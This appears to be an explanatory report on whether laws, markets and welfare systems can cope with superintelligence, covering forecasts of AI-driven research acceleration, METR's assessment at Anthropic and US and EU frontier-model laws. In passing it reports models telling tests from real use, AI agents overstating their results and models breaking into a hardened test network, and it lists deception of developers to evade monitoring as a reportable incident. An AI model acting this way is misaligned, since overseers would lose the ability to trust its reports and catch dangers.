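# Whether current governance and economic frameworks can cope with the transition to artificial superintelligence

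## What it means to cope with superintelligence

Artificial superintelligence is a hypothetical kind of AI that would greatly exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built it as of December 2026, but several large companies say they intend to, and laws, markets and welfare systems that developed without it would have to manage its arrival. Duncan Cass-Beggs, who directs work on global AI risks at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, said in February 2026 that it was among the scenarios for which the world is least ready, according to Republic World's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). His claim is hard to check without specifying what kind of AI arrives, which institutions have to be ready for it, and what they would have to be able to do.

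### Definitions

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economically important tasks. It has to match a competent worker, so that an employer could give it the job of an accountant or a sales manager and get acceptable results. Superintelligence has to beat the best people in nearly every field. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) expects AI to pass quickly from AGI to superintelligence. The essay gives the views of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. It cites the board game Go, where within a year AI went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. However, every game of Go has a clear winner, and much of what managers or diplomats do has no such clear measure of success.

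In the United States, "superintelligence" has acquired a second meaning. On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump signed an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order keeps the old statutory definition of AI, quoted in Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026), which covers roughly any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set. That would include a website that recommends films. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026), while California's governor told state agencies to keep the old term. The definition matters because some politicians want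 to ban superintelligence, and a ban that used the federal definition would cover ordinary software. From here on, this report uses the word only in its strict sense.

Strict definitions are also open to dispute. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects a long line of work that disputes what "intelligence" and "generality" mean, as well as the motives and scientific standing of claims about AGI. A regulator who had to decide whether a particular model met the definition would face the same dispute.

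Transformative AI is a looser term for AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Because the term describes effects rather than abilities, a system that could only do laboratory science might qualify, while an AGI that almost no employers had adopted would not, at least not yet. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative, but they expect its effects to be limited more by the speed of human and organisational change than by its abilities.

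Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. Until recently, people did nearly all of that work, including devising training methods, writing code, running experiments and deciding which results were worth keeping. When AI takes over some of these steps, the next model arrives sooner, and if that model is also better at the research, the one after it arrives sooner still. As long as one slow step needs a person, that step limits the speed of the whole loop. Giella quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who finds it "hard to imagine" that humanity could keep control if the loop ran "fully unconstrained".

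Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the strongest models of late 2026 write most of the code at the major AI companies. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) recounts that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said in August that it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking abilities in one of its models. "Critical" is the most dangerous rating in OpenAI's own safety framework. Results on open-ended work are weaker. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents produced in a test.

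### The frameworks in question

Legislatures write the rules on who may build, test and sell AI, and regulators apply them. Few such rules existed at the start of 2026. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, found that most efforts to manage the risks were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were beginning to turn some of them into law.

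Company law settles who controls a developer and whose interests its directors must serve, and capital markets supply the money. Anthropic, for instance, is a public benefit corporation, so its directors weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Competition law stops rival companies from agreeing to restrict what they make. This ordinarily protects customers, but it could prohibit an agreement to develop AI slowly, so a competition authority might have to prosecute a slowdown that a safety regulator would welcome.

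States have no common legislature or police force, so they rely on treaties, export controls and smaller arrangements, such as the AI-incident hotline that the White House has taken steps to set up with China.

Labour markets are best considered together with taxes and welfare because all three depend on one another. Most working-age households live mainly on wages, governments get much of their revenue from those wages, and unemployment benefits are designed on the assumption that most people who lose a job will find another. AI that could substitute for human thinking would strain all three at once.

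### Five tests

This report judges whether an institution can cope with superintelligence by whether it can see what is happening, decide in time, enforce its decision, correct its mistakes, and share gains and losses tolerably. An institution can cope without preventing every harm, as aviation authorities do even though aircraft still crash occasionally. These five criteria do not come from a statute or international standard. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) uses five different tests to judge whether AI is repeating the pattern of earlier technologies or breaking with it, including whether audits and incident reports reliably reduce harm and whether labour markets, schools and law adapt within years or buckle within months. Those tests apply to society as a whole, whereas this report assesses each institution separately because safety regulators, for example, could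 cope while the tax system could not.

To cope with superintelligence, regulators first need to be able to see what AI systems can do. Banks file regular accounts of their loans and capital, and examiners go in and check them, so supervisors don't have to rely on banks' public statements. An AI developer's products can be harder to examine than a loan book. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. One response is to use embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to an AI company. They are the industry's closest equivalent to resident bank examiners.

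People can disagree about whether a government decided in time, depending on which event they count from. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, China grounded the model the next day and the United States grounded it on March 13. Those responses were quick if measured from that crash, but not if measured from the first 737 MAX crash, which happened in Indonesia more than four months earlier. Bengio and colleagues describe the same difficulty for AI as an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

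A decision also has to be enforceable. Port inspectors can detain an unsafe ship whatever flag it flies, because every ship eventually has to come into port. Much enforcement depends on choke points like this, and AI may offer fewer of them. Makrehchi notes that nuclear fission requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, whereas a model spreads cheaply once its weights (the learned numbers that make it work) are out. Rules that companies set for themselves are even easier to escape. Bilge cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had dismantled the team responsible for judging whether a model had reached a dangerous threshold, about a week after the company's announcement on hacking.

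Aviation is at its best in correcting mistakes. Investigators independent of the airline and the manufacturer publish what went wrong, and the regulator can then order the same repair on every aircraft of the type. The method also applies to rules, since a legislature that regulates the wrong thing should be able to notice and repeal the rule. But it works only if people survive the mistake and can learn from it, and one of the deepest disagreements in the field is whether it applies to superintelligence. Bensinger and colleagues hold that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, the expected outcome is human extinction, which would leave nobody to correct the mistake.

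The question about gains and losses differs from the others because an institution could do everything else well and still distribute them badly. Unemployment insurance is a familiar way to share them. Employers, and in many countries workers too, pay into a fund while business is good, and people who lose their jobs draw on it. "Tolerably" is a low standard. It requires only that enough people can live with the result to keep supporting the system that produced it, not that the result be equal. A country would fail to meet this standard if its citizens lost their wages and received nothing in their place, even if its AI never harmed anyone.

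### The main camps

People who accept that AI is advancing fast still draw opposite conclusions about what to do.

- Those who would prohibit superintelligence want governments to forbid anyone to build it, as the US senator Bernie Sanders urged in a speech that Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, reported.
- Those who would pace development want to slow gains in capability without halting them, so that safety work can keep up, which is the proposal of Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.
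- Those who rely on adaptation, Kapoor and colleagues among them, expect AI to change society no faster than people and organisations can change, and would put the effort into reforming institutions and making society more resilient.
- Those who would build faster than rivals regard light regulation as the source of their country's lead, a view that the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) states as official policy.
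- Those who reject the framing, such as O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argue that the story of an inevitable superintelligence serves the companies, because it casts their leaders as the only people able to protect everyone else from it.

These positions overlap. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build AI first, which is also a common argument for building faster. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race is dangerous but does not trust the industry to police itself. The White House has been more trusting. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarizes its September terms to company leaders as press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. According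 to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, the vice president favored working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The balance in Washington may shift in January. In *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, Gioino (2026) points out that Sanders will then have a Senate majority behind him as he tries again for a ban. A ban would still need to pass the House of Representatives, and would need either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

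The camps disagree largely about which of the five tests will be hardest to pass. For MIRI's researchers it is correction, which leads them to support a ban. Amodei worries most about time. Kapoor and colleagues think there is more time than he fears. They expect that AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks, and they would like people to work on making the trials faster. *AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, set out an earlier version of this view and counted even electricity and the internet as "normal". Their case is weaker if a superintelligence could get around such bottlenecks, and much of their disagreement with the other camps is about whether it could. Advocates of building faster can point to enforcement, since an American law does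 not bind a Chinese laboratory. Critics of the whole framing care most about who ends up with the power. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) argued that pursuing autonomous systems that outperform humans tends to concentrate power, resources and decisions in "an engineering elite".

### Unready institutions and bad incentives

People often claim both that institutions are unready for superintelligence and that incentives push its development faster than is wise. These are separate problems, and a country could have either one alone. Amodei makes both claims. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. In January he wrote that it was unclear whether society's systems had the maturity to wield the power of AI, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, and in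 his September essay he added that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom.

Institutions can be unprepared even when nobody is rushing. Hospitals run out of beds when a new virus spreads, although no company profits from spreading it. Suppose a single public laboratory, with no rivals or investors, built AGI at a pace its scientists considered careful. The government that owned it might still depend on taxing wages and have no plan for a year in which wages fell by a third.

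Bad incentives can also exist where institutions are ready. In a credit boom, a bank has reason to lend more than is prudent because its managers collect their bonuses now and other people will share the losses later. If supervisors have made banks hold enough capital and deposits are insured, a few banks fail and the rest of the economy carries on, but the country would still have been richer without the imprudent lending.

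It is unclear whether incentives make AI development too fast or too slow. AI produces both harmful and beneficial externalities, which are effects of an action on people other than the one who decides. A developer has too little reason to wait if hospitals bear most of the damage when its model helps criminals break into their computers. But when a model helps to cure a disease, patients gain far more than the developer earns, which gives the developer too little reason to hurry. Amodei, who wants a slower pace, recalls in his September essay that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later. When the White House complains about "overly burdensome regulation", it is in effect claiming that bad rules would make development too slow.

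The two problems also need different remedies. A government that is unready can hire experts, demand information and redesign its taxes, and a delay helps only if somebody uses the time to prepare. If the problem is bad incentives, a better-staffed agency achieves little until rushing becomes less profitable for the companies, either through liability for damage or through a rule that binds every rival at once. Karpf has this in mind when he writes that regulation rewards some uses of a technology and punishes others. Readiness does affect the second claim, because the wise speed depends on how well the government can oversee the companies. A pace that would be reckless in a country whose officials learn about new models from press releases might be sensible in one that has assessors inside the companies.

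## How fast AI advances and how fast institutions respond

The claim that institutions are too slow for AI depends on estimates of two speeds, and either estimate could be wrong. AI may be advancing more slowly than its test scores suggest, or its effects on ordinary life may trail so far behind the technology that governments have decades to respond.

### Why timing matters

In June 2026, Amodei compared political institutions to the slow-speaking Treebeard, but he granted that legislatures are often slow for good reasons, because governments hold grave powers that they usually shouldn't use hastily. Still, Congress can take several years to act, and he thinks that in that time AI could go from "an amusing toy" to what he calls a country of geniuses in a datacenter. He feared that the steps policymakers were then taking were at least a year behind.

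Starting earlier is hard because of the Collingridge dilemma, named after the British academic David Collingridge. While a technology is young, a government can easily change its course, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say which change to make. Once the effects are clear, companies have invested and customers depend on the product, so changing course is difficult. For example, by the time planners understood what cars did to cities, millions of people lived in suburbs they could leave only by car.

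Amodei says that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic thought AI might one day help produce biological weapons, but could not say what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. A law written then might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. So the company backed laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results, hoping that legislators could later use the evidence to write precise rules. By June 2026 he thought the evidence had arrived, and he called for mandatory testing. Waiting for evidence works only if the time between clear evidence and serious harm is longer than the time it takes to pass a law. When a technology advances faster, there is less time before serious harm, but passing a law takes as long as before.

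### A century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) contains the most detailed argument that the mismatch will become extreme. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to substitute for human researchers would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" compares the growth of human and AI research. The number of human researchers grows by at most 4% a year. The paper measures AI research by the number of human researchers, working remotely, who would make the same contribution. In early 2025, the computing power used in the largest training runs was growing about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms were cutting the computation needed for a given performance about threefold a year. The paper estimates that progress of this kind cuts the computation needed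 to run a model of fixed ability about tenfold a year. The computing power available for running models was also growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these two trends multiply the number of "AI researchers" by about 25 each year.

MacAskill and Moorhouse say AI research effort is growing 600 times faster than human research effort, a ratio they get by dividing an annual increase of 2,400% by one of 4%. Comparing doubling times gives a ratio of roughly 80, since at these rates human research effort doubles about every 18 years and AI research effort about every two and a half months. Their argument still holds with the smaller ratio. While AI does only a small share of the world's research, its growth barely affects the total, but once AI contributes as much as all human researchers together, the total grows at nearly AI's rate. They expected AI to reach that point within two decades,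 and thought it could do so well within one.

More research does not bring proportionally more progress. The easiest discoveries come first, and researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for both with a standard model from the economics of growth:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology already reached, and α is a constant. The paper sets λ at 0.75 to allow for duplicated work and β at 2.4 to allow for easy ideas running out. With human research growing at 4% a year, technology improves in the long run by 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year. For technology to improve ten times as fast, research effort first has to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), about 21.5, and then grow by 40% a year to offset the loss of easy ideas. After ten years, research effort would be about 620 times its original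 level. In the paper's conservative scenario, in which training runs can grow no further, AI research effort still increases ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human effort.

The argument is weakest on physical experiments, since more thinking cannot make a patient respond to a drug sooner. The paper replies that mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation could advance enough to raise the average rate of progress, and that much of the extra thinking would go into designing better experiments. To be safe, it raises the required increase in effort to 10,000-fold. A footnote considers a harder case, in which AIs run out of work they can do in parallel and progress has to wait for experiments that people can only do one after another. A ten-million-fold increase in effort would then speed up technology only slightly more than tenfold, even before accounting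 for easy ideas running out, and the paper concedes that its case "no longer seems clear". Its conclusion therefore depends heavily on how much of science can proceed without waiting for results from the physical world.

Rapid change does not depend on recursive self-improvement, though that would make it faster still. Most inventions that help researchers do not set off a lasting loop. The Xerox 914 of 1959, the first successful plain-paper photocopier, saved its designers some trips to the library, but the gain ended almost at once. For a loop in AI software to keep accelerating, each doubling of research effort has to yield at least a doubling of performance, many times in a row. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of this at about even. One objection to such estimates is that some algorithms bring large savings only in very large training runs. Past progress in software may therefore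 have relied on growing computing power, which a software-only loop would lack. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the objection but expects its effect to be small if companies measure their progress every few months, as he guesses they do. He asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

People and their institutions do not speed up as technology does. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the past century happening ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". Routine procedures also cause delays. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a key US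 advisory meeting on the Pfizer vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results. This may be partly because the regulator has to give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings.

### How much AI already speeds up AI research

The fullest evidence on the present pace comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models. A small METR team spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, until October 29, 2026, doing roughly the work of two and a half full-time employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025,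 although 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

The main published measure of AI progress is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. It rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. Including models from every developer lowered the figure to 1.4. METR's staff were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. They also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

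Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Bot Mutiny adds that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it.

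Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why, if the pace of AI progress has doubled, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than twofold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Models improve through more training compute and better methods. If both normally contribute equally and compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If those also matter equally, a threefold gain requires nine times the labour. Cotra's range is four to nine, which she raises to about ten because easy ideas now run out sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12. The estimate is sensitive to her assumptions. If labour had 70% of the weight instead of half, about five times the labour would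 be enough.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well AI models do one part of a researcher's job, deciding which experiment to run next. To separate this from programming skill, the model under test described each experiment in general terms, and a second, fixed model wrote and ran the code without knowing whether its instructions came from a person or a machine. On eight tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempts of 24 human experts, with a confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Models' performance had been doubling every 3.0 months by that measure, and every 14.6 months when measured by the quality of the final result.

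Models did much worse at inventing something new in an October 2026 study by the research group Epoch AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) tested whether they could devise a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the human method. The result is compatible with METR's, because AI assistants can help a company's researchers work twice as fast even if the assistants still need the researchers' guidance.

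The same division appears when models judge ideas. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for other researchers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration on several measures but warned that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. Governing AI also involves a lot of work without checkable answers, so AI could speed up its own development before it is much help to the officials who oversee it.

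### Who has misjudged the speed

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. In October, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, were the least accurate. AI experts came closer but still expected progress to be slower than it was, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they passed that level by July. Todd was more bullish than most, yet he predicted a score of 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of the year, and models reached 94% by September.

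Specialists in AI risk also underestimated the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. He adds that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump. The acceleration becomes clear when the data include models that Anthropic had not released, which most governments cannot see.

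Company leaders could still be wrong about what comes next, despite a good record over 18 months. They benefit from high expectations, and when a technology accelerates, the most optimistic forecasters will look most accurate whatever their reasons. Todd's examples also concern test scores and revenue, which are easier to measure than changes in how people live and work. But the record does weaken one argument for waiting, which is that enthusiasts always exaggerate how fast AI will advance.

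### What a delay of 18 months means

If a legislature passes a rule that takes 18 months to come into force, and the quantity it is meant to control doubles every 3 months, that quantity will be 64 times the level the legislators had in mind when the rule takes effect. If the quantity doubles every 12 months, it will be about 2.8 times that level. The factor is 2^(L/D), where L is the delay and D is the doubling time. Shortening the delay to 6 months reduces the factors to 4 and about 1.4, so quick procedures help far more when the technology advances fast.

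*TasteVal* finds two different rates of progress in the same models. Over 18 months, its doubling times imply a 64-fold improvement in efficiency but only about a 2.4-fold improvement in final results. To estimate how far behind it would be, a government would first have to decide which of these it cared about. Both may also become harder to measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report this difficulty in METR's latest results on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

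Harm also does not grow in proportion to benchmark results. A model that is 64 times as efficient with experiments can reach the same result with a sixty-fourth of the computing power, but that does not make it 64 times as dangerous. Harm depends on what people use a model for, how many of them have access to it and how well their targets can defend themselves. It can also jump at a threshold. If a break-in takes ten steps, a model that completes nine does no damage, while one that completes all ten gets in, even though it might score only slightly higher on a test that counts steps. The factor of 64 indicates how outdated the assumptions behind a rule could become, but harm could grow by much less than that, or by more.

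Even the developers' own warning systems lag behind AI progress. Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The company's public risk report of August 2026 described the speed-up as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version said the true figure was plausibly above 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. That review appeared on November 5, nearly four months after those models. In the same week, as Cotra notes, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, the company said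 it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

### The case for adaptation

Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI will keep improving quickly but deny that society will change at the same speed. They set out this view in November 2026, when they announced a research organisation called the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. They sorted opinion about AI by whether people take seriously its power to transform society, and whether they take seriously the bottlenecks between a new ability and its effects.

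Kapoor and colleagues argue that many AI chief executives take only AI's power seriously and expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. They think some of the industry's fiercest critics share this expectation and therefore concentrate on slowing the technology down. Other people see the obstacles but treat existing professions and rules as fixed, and want AI to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues think this can also do harm, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They want more people to take both AI's power and the obstacles seriously.

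Before a hospital can benefit from a model that reads scans better than its radiologists, the regulator has to approve it, and managers have to buy it, connect it to the records system and agree on who is liable for its errors. The staff also have to change how they divide the work. A better model shortens few of these steps. Drugs take even longer. Amodei estimates that they typically take seven to eight years to get through the American or European approval process, so a drug candidate that AI found this month would reach patients in 2033 or 2034. The two sides have similar views on this. Amodei wants regulators to prepare to accept simulations in place of some trials, and Kapoor and colleagues ask what stands in the way of testing drugs by computer.

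Kapoor and colleagues emphasise resilience because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, a careful company can align its own model, so that it does what people intend, but criminals will use another. Keeping the technology in a few hands will not work for long either. Society then has to be able to withstand harm and recover, with sound software, working backups and hospitals that can run for a week without their computers. Kapoor and colleagues favour many defences, including alignment, and call resilience the most neglected. They think institutions provide stability in a turbulent period but need serious reform.

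The strength of the position depends on whether the bottlenecks last. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect strong pressure to remove them. They argue that if one country waived its planning permits and let automated factories multiply as fast as possible, it would soon have most of the world's industry, and other countries would have to follow or fall behind. Todd's revenue figures also suggest that customers are taking up AI faster than forecasters expected. But buying AI is easier than reorganizing around it, and a firm can spend a great deal on AI without changing its departments, job descriptions or approval procedures.

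### Harms that need no wide adoption

Cyberattack is a hard case for this view because an attacker can skip most of the bottlenecks. Once a criminal gang has a new model and a target, it can attack without the agreement a hospital would need from its staff, its lawyers and a regulator before using the same model.

AI's ability to break into computer networks has grown within months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, builds simulated company networks and measures how far a model can break into them. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat its small, weakly defended network. On December 1, the institute reported that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest network, without human help, in every run they completed (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, 2026). The testers had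 hardened this network and had not deliberately planted any way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.

The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. Nobody was defending the network, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. Real criminals also have to turn a break-in into money without getting caught, which takes time and people. Even so, the models advanced from the weak network to the hardened one in less than eight months. If a rule with an 18-month delay had passed on the day of the first success, it would still have been more than ten months from taking effect when the models succeeded on the hardened network.

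For attacks of this kind, the speed at which people and organisations change determines how quickly defences improve, but has much less effect on attackers. A hospital that takes six weeks to install a security update is slow to protect itself for the same reasons that it is slow to adopt AI. This strengthens Kapoor and colleagues' case for resilience, because the update keeps attackers out whichever model they use, but it also makes slow adoption less reassuring. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses, but every clinic and water company still has to install the repair, and an attacker needs only one that has not. Kapoor and colleagues themselves accept that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time, and resilience in cybersecurity takes a good deal of time to build.

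## What current law lets governments see and stop

The law on frontier models, the most capable AI models at any given time, mostly requires developers to publish or report information, and very little of it lets officials stop a model.

In the United States, the states have gone further than Congress. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has applied since January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copy much of it and take effect on January 1, 2027. All three cover models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and they reserve most duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more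 than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine those that do not. Developers of models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The delays that the Commission proposed in November 2025 concerned AI in sensitive uses such as hiring and did not change these dates.

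Congress has passed no law on frontier models. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers may give federal agencies access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners (Holland & Knight, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the scheme covers. Agencies had until August 1 to devise a classified test of models' hacking ability, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The order gives no specifics on safety testing, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026).

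### One model from training to accident

Suppose a company in San Francisco earns $10 billion a year. In January 2027 it starts training a model well above the American threshold. It begins using the model for its own research in April and selling it across the United States and Europe in July. In September the model causes a serious accident.

| Step | California, New York, Illinois | European Union | US federal government |
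|---|---|---|---|
| Training | New York and Illinois: a statement of owners and contacts. California: no notice | Notice within two weeks of reaching the threshold | Nothing |
| Use inside the company | A summary of the company's own risk assessments, normally every three months | Little | Nothing |
| Release | A public report, by the day of release | Technical documents on request; the Commission can restrict or recall the model | Voluntary access for up to 30 days |
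| Serious incident | California: report within 15 days. New York and Illinois: within 72 hours | Report "without undue delay" | No general duty |

New York forbids large developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement must list owners, addresses and contacts, but not what the model can do. The European notice is more useful because it can arrive during training. The developer must send it within two weeks of knowing that the model will reach the threshold. None of these laws lets an official halt training, so if engineers noticed that a half-trained model had begun to deceive them, the company would decide whether to continue.

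From April, the model writes the company's code and runs its experiments, although no customer has seen it. Recursive self-improvement would begin at this stage. California requires the company to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. In New York, the state has to agree to the schedule. Officials therefore learn what the company has concluded, but they have no right to test the model. Three months is also a long interval, because the model's skill at choosing experiments would double in that time if it grew as fast as *TasteVal* found in recent models.

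Employees may give officials more information than the summaries contain. A California law protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger. Other staff, including most engineers who train models, must rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

When the company releases the model in July, it must publish a report on its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The report can come out at the same time as the model, so officials may see it no sooner than customers do. The company may redact trade secrets and security details if it explains why and keeps the originals for five years. None of the three states can delay the release.

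Illinois is the first state to require an independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audits start in 2028. Under the bill as the state Senate passed it, the auditor sees unredacted documents, may have no financial interest in the developer and receives a fee that does not depend on the result. But the auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the law, and the main duty is to follow a safety framework that the company itself writes, so a company that promised little could pass. California has the same weakness. It punishes a developer for breaking its own framework but lets the developer rewrite that framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

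The European Commission can go further. It can demand documents, test the model itself, require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and fine the company if it refuses. But these powers apply only if the model is on the European market, and they would not stop the company from using it in San Francisco. A recall also works only if the model runs on the company's own servers, because anyone who has downloaded published weights still has a working copy.

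After the September accident, the company has 15 days from discovery to report to California, and 72 hours from the point at which it has reason to believe that a reportable incident has occurred to tell New York and Illinois. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it has to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But only a "critical safety incident" starts any of these clocks. The states count four kinds:

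- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's deception of its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

A model that broke into a payroll system and caused $40 million of damage would probably fall outside all four, unless someone was hurt or the model had deceived its developer. The public would learn little even about a reportable accident, because the reports are exempt from public-records laws. California's first anonymised annual summary is due in January 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

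### Penalties and staff

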